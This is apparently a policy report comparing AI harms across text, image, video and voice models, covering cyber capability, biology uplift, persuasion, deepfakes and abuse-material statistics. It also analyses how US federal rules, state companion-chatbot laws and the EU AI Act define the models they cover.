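The best-documented danger from language models is hacking. Much of it involves agents, which are models connected to other software so that they can run programs and act on the results. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to thirteen months). Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, in which the model gets a description of a known flaw and must write code that takes advantage of it.

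Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence of a large improvement in it is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, so extra spending could explain the rise just as well as a better model. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

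Direct tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the finding on attacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users.

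Help with biological weapons is harder to measure, because it depends partly on people's practical laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading LLMs of the time, without the usual safety classifiers.

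Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the LLM group was 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with no effect. The LLM group did get further through the work. For 21 of the 22 stages that the team tracked, more people reached the stage in the LLM group than in the other group.

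The trial is out of date as a measure of current risk. In the cloning task, the LLMs often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, but they are less likely to fix poor pipetting. The trial also shows that this harm can involve images and video as well as text. Sixty per cent of the LLM users uploaded images for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A law on biological risks that covered only text-in, text-out models would not cover the kind of product that most of the LLM users used.

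### Persuasion and emotional dependence

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with a person or a model. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

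The models' advantage seems to come from volume. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took a minute and a half, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People also act on such conversations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade participants to sign real petitions. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat. However, the researchers paid all 14,779 participants, and a campaign would find it harder to get strangers to talk to a chatbot for seven minutes. The approaches that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures, so testing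 only opinions may mislead a regulator who cares about behaviour.

Emotional dependence on chatbots results more from the design of the product than from the underlying model. A company selling a companion app can give an LLM a personality and a memory of earlier conversations, and have it send messages that encourage the user to return. Without those features, the same LLM might be used as a coding assistant. A voice or an animated face could well strengthen the attachment, so a law on companion products would have little reason to cover only text.

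### Sexual images and abuse material

Image, video and voice models can cause harm with or without deceiving anyone. A fake photograph of a damaged parcel does harm only if somebody believes it, while a fake nude picture humiliates the person in it even if every viewer knows that it is fake. A label saying "made with AI" therefore helps only against deception.

The 2026 scandal over the chatbot Grok's images and the EU's ban on nudification tools both concerned sexual fakes of real people. Some of the firmest numbers are for British children. Report Remove, a service that blocks sexual images of children at their own request, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have been made with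 ordinary editing software. According to ESCB, a British child-safeguarding body, 268 of the reports that the service acted on by the end of June involved both confirmed abuse material and a suspected fake. These figures leave out all adults, as well as children who told nobody.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material worldwide and works to remove it, counts AI-generated material separately. The table's 2024 figures for images and for the total are calculated from the IWF's published growth rate.

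| AI-generated material the IWF assessed as criminal | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Both together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | – |

*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) describes the 2025 total as a 14% increase. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. The number of still images then recovered, and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the half-year count for 2026 was 40% above the count for all of 2025, though its 2025 total of 4,512 differs slightly from the IWF's annual figure.

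These numbers cover only what analysts found and assessed, which may be a small part of what exists. They can also jump for reasons unrelated to the number of offenders. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes, for example, that some creators generate large sets of pictures of the same child. In 2025, AI accounted for 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded and about 5% of the criminal videos.

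Offenders do not need advanced tools to make this material. Many websites can generate a sexual video from one photograph of a child, and offenders share models of known victims so that others can make their own material. The nudification app, one of the eight test systems, is also simple to build.

### Impersonation and false depictions

Deception is a more familiar worry. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) cites an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) describes other studies in which listeners could not reliably spot synthetic speech even when they knew to listen for it. A caller who sounds like a relative in trouble can therefore deceive someone without using any images.

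People also use images for smaller frauds. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) mention customers who allegedly used AI-altered photographs of rotten or damaged goods to claim refunds. They also report that a California court imposed sanctions over a fake video of a real witness.

How well such fakes work depends on whether people can recognise them. Researchers usually show volunteers a mixture of real and synthetic items and ask which is which, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) reports an early baseline from more than 3,000 people. Their accuracy was below 50% for images and never above 60% for text or audio.

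Later experiments used newer generators. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online game that mixed easy and difficult images, while *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used images chosen to be difficult. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) paired each video of an everyday scene made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney with real footage on the same topic.

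| Experiment | Material | Participants | Correct overall | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | Images of mixed quality, August 2024 | About 12,500 | 62% | Landscapes were hardest, portraits easiest |
| Pavão | Difficult Midjourney images | 165 | 54% | Repeated attempts helped little |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs of the sort people submit in disputes | 136 | 64.8% | 48.5% and 51.0% on the two strongest generators |
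| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video clips | 87 | 60% | 43% on clips made from text alone |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent video clips, November 2025 | 973 | 62.5% | 45% in the lowest-scoring quarter |

The results for images and video fall in the same range, but each team chose its own material, so the two may not be equally convincing. The generator may matter more than the medium. Tan and colleagues gave the same 200 descriptions to six image generators, and people did no better than chance on pictures from the best two. In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, viewers recognised 79% of clips animated from a still image as AI-generated, nearly twice the share for clips made from text.

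An overall percentage can also overstate how well people detect AI images. About two thirds of the images in Roca and colleagues' game were synthetic, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have beaten the average. Detection also varies with subject matter. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people identified 58% of AI images of everyday life but only 40% of those showing more sensitive situations, which are presumably the most relevant to a law on deception.

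People can also mistake genuine material for fake. The three images that misled the most players in the online game were all real photographs from US archives. If people come to doubt real footage, a politician caught on film can claim that the film is fake. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers already lean towards calling clips synthetic, but the viewers in their study answered "real" slightly more than half the time. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips and an average of 57% of the synthetic ones.

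Software cannot yet reliably replace human judgement in detecting fake images. The four multimodal chat models that Tan and colleagues tested never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from one leading generator. Roca and colleagues report over 95% accuracy for a specialised detector on their own dataset. The gap helps explain why legislators have turned to marking synthetic content at the source.

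Xue and colleagues' participants overestimated their ability ranking by almost 13 percentile points on average. Those who were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips. This is a correlation, and the survey asked about intentions, so it is weaker evidence about what people share in daily life.

### Harms that cross the division

Bias can occur in different kinds of systems. An LLM that ranks job applicants can place women lower, an image generator asked for a surgeon can keep drawing men, and a hiring formula in a spreadsheet can favour people whose careers had no interruptions. The output matters to the applicant because an employer uses it to make a decision.

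Text and image models can also both reproduce their training data, such as a passage from a novel or an illustrator's work. *A Practical Synthesis of Detecting AI-Generated Textual, Visual, and Audio Content* (2025) lists the forgery of art and design among the dangers of visual models, and writers have a similar complaint about text. With abuse material, the copying itself injures people, because offenders train models on pictures of real victims.

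Many frauds use several media. A criminal might use an LLM to write a script and answer the victim's questions, and a voice model to speak the words in the voice of the victim's employer. The text is harmless on its own, but the voice model depends on it for the words. If separate laws covered the two models, each provider could plausibly argue that the other's model caused the harm.

Child sexual abuse material raises concerns about text as well as images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that coding agents may help offenders build and maintain websites and apps. A proposed EU directive would criminalise written instructions for abuse along with the images. IWF has also found abuse imagery on AI companion sites, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), so a single product may raise concerns about both its conversations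 and its pictures.

### Whether video is a separate problem

Video would deserve its own category if it were much more convincing than still images or made a new kind of harm possible. There is little evidence that it is more convincing. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated the message of a fully synthetic video, with synthetic narration, slightly less credible than the baseline video's (5.64 against 6.18). The detection experiments also gave similar results for images and video.

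Severity is a better argument. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated abuse videos of 2025 in its most serious category, compared with 23% of the AI-generated images. Real videos also fall into that category more often than real images, at 43% against 15%. This is expected, because the category mostly covers sexual acts, while many of the images show a child posing. AI does appear to widen the difference, which might justify heavier penalties or more police attention for video. But the law forbids the same act in both cases, and the earliest AI videos that IWF analysts saw, in early 2024, were made by putting a child's face into existing pornography.

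The main gap in this evidence is sound. Both video experiments in the table used silent clips, although Veo 3 and similar generators produce speech with matching lip movements. A familiar face speaking in a familiar voice may fool people whom the face or the voice alone would not, especially in a live call. If video adds a distinct harm, it will probably come from this combination. So far, the evidence mostly shows video extending harms that still images already cause.

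### Content, capability and product

A model's modality, the kind of content it produces, explains some of the differences in harm. A text-only LLM cannot produce a fake photograph of a neighbour or clone a voice, so for these harms a weak image or audio model is more dangerous than a highly capable text-only one.

The risks of hacking and help with weapons depend on a model's general capability. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Mythos "a general-purpose language model with frontier cybersecurity capabilities". Earlier models also wrote fluent text and code, but they rarely produced exploits that let an attacker run any program on the target machine. The link between capability and risk is not exact. Epoch AI mentions a startup's claim that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Still, nothing suggests that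 a small model for summarising emails should fall under the same rules as Mythos just because both produce text.

How a company offers a product can matter as much as the model inside it. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it for defence. A nudification app and an image generator with working filters can share nearly all their parameters. The table applies these distinctions to the eight test systems, assuming an ordinary version of each.

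| Harm | What it mainly depends on | Test systems that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, help with biological weapons | General capability | The text-only LLM, multimodal chat model and diffusion language model, if strong enough |
| Persuasion in conversation | Capability, speed and access to an audience | The same three |
| Emotional dependence | How a company offers the product | The same three, if sold as companions |
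| Sexual images of real people | Modality and safeguards | The multimodal chat model, image generator, video generator and nudification app |
| False pictures of events | Modality and realism | The multimodal chat model, image generator and video generator |
| Voice impersonation | Modality | The video generator, if it produces speech |
| Biased decisions about people | The use of the output | The three language models and the spreadsheet formula |

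The upscaler does not appear in the table, but it can be harmful in some settings because it adds plausible detail that the original picture did not contain. This is fine for a holiday photograph but could be disastrous for a blurred face in a criminal trial. The diffusion language model generates its output much as an image generator does, but it poses the same dangers as any other language model.

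## Definitions that name large language models

Some rules name large language models (LLMs) as their subject. The main American example is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it places no requirements on companies that do not sell to the government.

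The order defines the models it covers by their ability to answer in words, so an image generator can fall outside it, even though two of the order's three examples of biased AI concern images. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, although it did so for people of other races. In the only text example, a model told a user not to "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

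### The definition, element by element

Section 2(c) of the order defines an LLM as a generative AI model "trained on vast, diverse datasets" that enable it to answer users' prompts in natural language.

| Element | What it requires | How clear the test is |
|---|---|---|
| "generative AI model" | The model produces new content | Mostly clear, though the order does not define "generative" |
| "trained on" | The model learned from data | Clear; a chatbot that follows a hand-written script is out |
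| "vast" | A large amount of training data | No number and no unit |
| "diverse" | Varied training data | No measure of variety |
| "enable" | The ability to answer comes from that data | Clear in ordinary cases |
| "natural-language responses" | Output in a human language, such as English | Clear for written answers, less so for speech or for words inside a picture |
| "to user prompts" | The model reacts to what a user submits | Clear for a chatbot, doubtful for translation software |

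The most useful element of the order's definition is "natural-language responses", because anyone can check it by typing a question and reading the answer. It doesn't depend on how the network works, so it covers language models that generate text by diffusion as well as conventional ones. It also excludes protein models of any size. Although the order names a technology, its definition is mostly about the output, so it avoids the main faults of a clause about "transformer-based" models.

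The phrase "vast, diverse datasets" is much weaker. Suppose a contractor trains a model from scratch on two million of an agency's own letters to answer questions about benefits. It is unclear whether two million letters are vast, and they are hardly diverse. If the contractor instead retrains a general LLM on the same letters, the LLM's original training data clearly satisfy the definition. Only the second model is certain to be an LLM in law, even though both could give claimants the same answers.

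Outsiders would struggle to settle such a case, since developers disclose little about their data. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. The phrase happens to match the order but gives no way to measure diversity. This vagueness affects small and specialised models, but not the leading chatbots, whose training data are clearly vast.

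The word "large" causes a similar problem. The order defines "LLM" as "a large language model" and then describes what that is, so a vendor could argue that a small model is not covered even if it fits the description. The government's guidance gives this argument some support, because one passage refers to "an LLM or small language model" as if they were different things. The guidance does not give a size that separates them.

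The definition does not require a model to produce only language, so a multimodal chat model that writes answers and also draws is an LLM under the order. The neutrality rule forbids developers from intentionally encoding ideological judgements into an LLM's "outputs", and a picture is an output. The rule therefore applies to pictures of altered Founding Fathers if the model that drew them can also hold a conversation, but not if a stand-alone image generator drew them. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a chat product calls a separate image model.

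### How the rules extend to image and voice tools

Section 4 of the order partly provides for this gap by requiring the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies spend and buy, to list factors for deciding whether to apply the principles to "AI models other than LLMs". OMB's director responded on 11 December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

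For LLMs the memorandum is binding. Every new solicitation or order for one must include contract terms on both principles, however the agency plans to use the model. The agency must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results;
- guidance for users;
- a way to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

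Agencies should treat such requirements as material to payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

Agencies have a much lighter duty for other generative tools. Appendix A covers tools for "image, voice, or multimodal generation" in one sentence, under which agencies shall, "where practicable, use this guidance to inform the documentation requirements". This duty covers only documentation, and an agency can skip it if it finds it impracticable. The principles themselves apply to an image generator only if the agency decides that they should. The appendix has a heading for the factors that the order requested, but the only one it gives for these tools is practicability. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reported that agencies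 should also use the guidance for image and voice tools, which is accurate but makes the duty sound firmer than it is.

Suppose a federal department buys an LLM to write captions for an exhibition on the Founding Fathers, and an image generator to illustrate it. If the captions are slanted and the vendor will not fix the model, the department can end the contract and charge the vendor. If the image generator changes the Founders' race, the department has the same remedy only if it chose to write the order's principles into that contract. Otherwise, a model card may be its only basis for a complaint. A reader of the order's examples would expect the LLM and the image generator to be treated the other way around.

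The appendix also lists multimodal tools among models "other than LLMs", even though a multimodal chat model meets the order's definition of an LLM. The binding duty is better read as applying to any model that answers in words, because a memorandum that implements an order can hardly exclude models that the order's definition includes. The multimodal tools in the appendix would then be those that do not answer in words, such as one that turns a photograph and a melody into a video.

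Agencies need not apply the memorandum to an LLM obtained under a free, open-source licence, although they should still check whether it fits the principles before using it. The department in the example would therefore have fewer obligations if it downloaded such a model for its captions than if it bought the same model from a reseller. The exception depends on how the agency obtained the model, even though the captions could be equally biased in both cases.

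The memorandum also expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date. If OMB let the memorandum lapse, agencies would still have to buy only truthful and neutral LLMs, but the sentence about image and voice tools would no longer apply.

### What agencies have done since

The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Two weeks after the deadline, Hickok argued that the rules had little effect on products already in use. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they exercise an option to extend, and most leading developers already had contracts. For example, xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its chatbot Grok at $0.42 per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's own organisation had warned OMB that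 Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok also objected that the memorandum relies on vendors' tests of their own models and does not require independent evaluation.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts other agencies buy through, has done the most to turn the principles into standard terms. The scope of those terms changed with each draft. The March 2026 version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied the order's definition of an LLM but applied the principles to any "AI system", which would have extended them to image generators. It would also have required a stand-alone image upscaler to be "a neutral, nonpartisan tool", a requirement that makes little sense for software that sharpens photographs.

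In June GSA narrowed the clause to LLMs. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe this as a concession to companies that had found the March draft too broad. The June draft exempted LLMs inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and LLM features that were incidental to what the government was buying. But it also made the neutrality rule more specific, barring contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgements through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) or the documents that a model consults.

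The clause named LLMs but did not make clear which layer of technology it covered. The draft's term "LLM AI system" included components around the model, such as user interfaces, monitoring software and knowledge bases. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) objected that a company could not tell whether the clause covered original models, products with a model inside, platforms that offer access to models, or all of these. An ordinary search engine might be covered merely because an LLM used its results. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the clause to cover only the developers of LLMs. That would have exempted many of its other members, which build products on other companies' models. The complaint was still fair, because most of the duties concerned things that only the original developer controls.

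GSA issued its final AI contract clause in late September, effective 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, chatbot, agentic system, document tool or similar product in which LLM functionality is a "material feature" and which handles government data. An image-only generator does not fit that description, but a drawing program that uses an LLM to interpret requests might, depending on whether the LLM functionality counts as material.

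GSA also weakened the duty. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use at any time. An agency that relied on this clause alone would arguably fall short of the order, which requires contract terms on both principles. The clause also does not address the images criticised in the order.

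### Companion laws

Legislators can also regulate conversational AI without mentioning LLMs. New York and California have done this for AI companions, products that simulate a friend or partner. New York's General Business Law defines AI in the same words as the U.S. Code and adds a definition of "AI companion". California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, uses the term "companion chatbot".

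| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Core test | A system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" | An AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" |
| Signs of a relationship | It remembers earlier sessions or preferences, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters | It has humanlike features and can sustain a relationship over several interactions |
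| Main exclusions | Customer service; products whose design and marketing mainly concern efficiency, research or technical help; internal business tools | Bots that serve only for customer service, business operations, research or technical help; game characters that can discuss only the game; voice-controlled speakers that form no lasting relationship |

Neither definition refers to training data or network design. New York's definition requires all three signs, so the same LLM can be an AI companion in one product but not in another.

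The two laws differ most on general-purpose chatbots. New York's definition depends on what a system's makers designed it to do, and the law exempts products meant primarily for research or efficiency. California's definition depends on what a system can do, and its exemption covers only bots that have no other uses. A general assistant that remembers its users and talks sympathetically about a divorce could well be a companion chatbot in California, even if its maker sells it for office work. In New York, the maker would have a good argument that it is exempt.

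A companion app that sends pictures during conversations falls under both New York's and California's laws. Suppose an app remembers that its user quarrelled with a sister, asks the next day how things are, and sends AI-generated selfies as they talk. It has all the features New York's law requires, and the selfies don't exclude it. That law defines generative AI to include images, video and audio as well as text. The app also meets California's definition because the user talks to it through a natural-language interface. An app that only sent pictures, without any conversation, would fall outside both laws.

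A law can cover a chatbot without regulating the images it produces. New York mainly requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. Neither duty has much to do with images. California also requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material. The legislature did not need a separate definition of image generators to add this rule, because it had defined the product by its relationship with the user and not by the medium.

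### The case for naming language models

A narrow definition is useful partly because its central test is easy to apply. A buyer can tell from a short trial whether a product answers in words. By contrast, GSA's March draft covered almost every kind of AI system, and the agency abandoned that scope within months.

A narrow definition also suits some duties better than a broad one. The order requires an LLM to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A chatbot can write that historians disagree about how many Vikings settled in a region. An image generator has to give each Viking a face, a hair colour and a cloak, whether or not anyone knows what they looked like, and has no text in which to mark those details as guesses. Many people who ask for a picture also want something imaginary, so it is unclear when a picture would be untruthful. Similarly,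 the duty in the companion laws to respond properly to talk of suicide makes sense only for a product that converses.

Truthfulness has proved hard to require, even of text. Hickok doubts that LLMs have any mechanism for determining what is factual. According to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir raised major objections to the June draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles". BSA called the principles infeasible to implement. If GSA had to settle for "reasonable efforts" on written answers, a stricter rule for pictures would probably have fared worse.

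But this argument justifies limiting only the truth-seeking principle to LLMs. The order's neutrality principle also fits images. If a developer secretly instructs a model to change the race of people users ask it to depict, the manipulation is the same in text and images. The documents that M-26-04 lets agencies request, such as system prompts and descriptions of content filters, would expose the instruction in either case. Agencies could also test an image generator with pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, much as the memorandum suggests for political topics. The order could have applied the neutrality principle to all generative models, but it used one definition for both principles, which excludes the image generators behind its best-known example.

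Deleting "trained on vast, diverse datasets" would also improve the definition. The remaining words would still exclude image generators, protein models and spreadsheets. They would cover small language models, which should be included because a biased answer to a citizen's question is unacceptable whatever the model's size.

### The eight test systems

The table applies the order's definition as written. The last column shows how M-26-04 treats each product when an agency buys it from a vendor.

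| System | LLM under the order? | Deciding element | Duty on an agency that buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only LLM | Yes | Answers in natural language | Contract terms on both principles |
| 2. Multimodal chat model | Yes | Answers in natural language, and need not do only that | The same, despite the appendix's mention of multimodal tools |
| 3. Image-only generator | No | Produces pictures | Documentation where practicable |
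| 4. Text-to-video generator | Probably not | Produces video, but some models add speech | Documentation where practicable |
| 5. Image upscaler | No | Produces pictures | Documentation where practicable, if it counts as image generation |
| 6. Diffusion language model | Yes | Answers in natural language | Contract terms on both principles |
| 7. Nudification app | No | Produces pictures | Documentation where practicable, in the unlikely event of a purchase |
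| 8. Spreadsheet formula | No | Neither generates content nor learned from data | None |

New York's companion law could apply to the same three systems that count as LLMs, but only if a company gave them a companion's memory and had them ask emotional questions as a companion does.

The video generator is the least certain case. A user can ask Veo 3 or a similar model for a clip of a teacher explaining the tides, and the model will produce spoken English. That speech is literally a natural-language response to a user prompt. A court would probably reject this reading, since few people would call a video generator a language model. A drafter could remove the doubt by inserting "written" before "natural-language responses", but that would exempt a voice assistant that answers factual questions aloud.

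## Definitions based on general capability

Executive Order 14319 excludes image generators because they do not respond in words. The EU's AI Act instead classifies models by how many different tasks they can perform. Image generators are harder to classify this way, because making many kinds of picture could count as one task or many.

### Article 3(63), element by element

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in Article 3(63). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) set out how the Commission will apply the definition.

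| Element | What it requires | Does an image-only generator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI model" | A trained model, as distinct from the product around it | Yes |
| "including where" the training used much data and "self-supervision at scale" | Nothing; it describes a typical case, in which the data supply their own answers, as when a program hides the next word | – |
| "displays significant generality" | Breadth, with no measure of it | Disputed |
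| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Many tasks, and a fair standard in each | Disputed |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Nothing; a free download counts as much as a paid service | – |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Other companies can build products on the model | Yes |
| Exception for research, development and prototyping before release | The model is on the market | Yes, once it is on sale |

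The two phrases about generality and tasks are the difficult part of the definition, and the Act's preamble helps somewhat in interpreting them. Under Recital 98, a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Recital 99 calls large generative models "a typical example" of a general-purpose model because they can flexibly generate content "such as in the form of text, audio, images or video". But recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, so a company could still argue that its image generator doesn't meet the definition in the article itself.

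### The Commission's criterion

The Commission decided that it could not list every task a GPAI model must perform, and that companies needed something simple to check. Its guidelines therefore give an "indicative criterion" under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text.

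The Commission lists language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and writes that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It concedes that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many different visual outputs, which allows "flexible content generation" suited to many distinct tasks. This justification nearly repeats the wording of recital 99 and adds no evidence for the legislators' view.

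A model that meets the criterion is not a GPAI model if it "exceptionally" lacks generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that does not meet it can still be one if it is general enough. The guidelines give ten examples, and they classify the specialised models on the assumption that each performs well only at its intended task.

| Example | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
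|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | Yes | Likely |
| Language model with less training and few abilities | No, too little compute | No |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, it generates text | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | No |
| Upscaling images | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
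| Making music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, it sings words | No |
| Making sound effects, with poor speech | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Modelling the weather | No, wrong kind of output | No |

Six of the nine excluded models meet the criterion and are excluded only by the exception, which is a large share for a rule about exceptional cases. Oddly, the Commission treats the upscaler as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images". Read literally, the criterion covers only models that make images from text, so an upscaler, which starts from an image, would not meet it. The upscaler is excluded under either reading, but the maker of a large photo-editing model would want to know which one applies.

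None of the ten is an ordinary image or video generator. Suppose a company trains a large model to make photographs of shoes from written descriptions. The model meets the criterion, but the company could credibly claim the exception. If the company then adds hats, furniture and people, the claim gets weaker, and the guidelines don't specify when it fails.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission may later use benchmarks to judge generality. The Commission does not seem to have changed the criterion in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's survey of developments up to the end of July, restates the criterion, and the amendments to the Act it describes do not change the definition.

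### Whether making pictures is one task or many

An image generator might produce a shoe advertisement, a floor plan, a film storyboard and a diagram of the heart. These count as one task if tasks are defined by input and output, because the system turns a description into a picture each time, but as four if tasks are defined by purpose, because a business might otherwise give each job to a different person.

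Counting a model's tasks by purpose fits the Act better than counting them by input and output. The Commission explains that GPAI providers carry a special responsibility because other companies build many kinds of product on their models. The same applies to a model that serves advertisers, architects and film-makers, even if it only makes pictures. Counting by input and output cannot be the intended method, because an LLM would then also have only one task, continuing a text, and the definition would apply to almost nothing.

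But if tasks are counted by purpose, generating music also seems to involve many tasks, since a lullaby, an advertising jingle and a film score serve different purposes. Recital 99 also lists audio next to images. Yet the Commission treats generating music as a narrow set of tasks, without explaining why it treats the many kinds of song differently from the many kinds of picture. Pictures may serve more varied purposes, since a map or a diagram conveys information in a way that a tune does not, but this is a difference of degree and seems a weak reason to apply the law to one industry and not the other.

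The Commission's other examples support the case that image generators have general capability. It counts upscaling as one narrow set of tasks and filling in missing parts of an image as another. By this count, a generator that can do both, and can also remove a background or colour an old photograph, performs several distinct tasks.

A sceptic could reply that all of these draw on the same skill, knowing what pictures look like, whereas translating a contract and debugging a program have much less in common. If so, success at problems that are not really about making pictures would be better evidence of generality.

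### Video models on tasks they were not trained for

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 for general capability. They gave the model a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, and it produced an eight-second video meant to show the solution. In a maze, for example, a red circle had to slide along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. They did not retrain the model for any task, and they analysed 18,384 videos.

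The researchers first tested Veo 3 broadly on 62 tasks, making twelve videos for each and judging the results themselves. The model could sometimes sharpen blurred photographs, show how objects float or fall, sort numbers and solve simple sudokus. They counted even one success in twelve as a sign of ability, which is a generous standard. They then measured performance on seven tasks more carefully. The numbers in the table are for the best of ten attempts.

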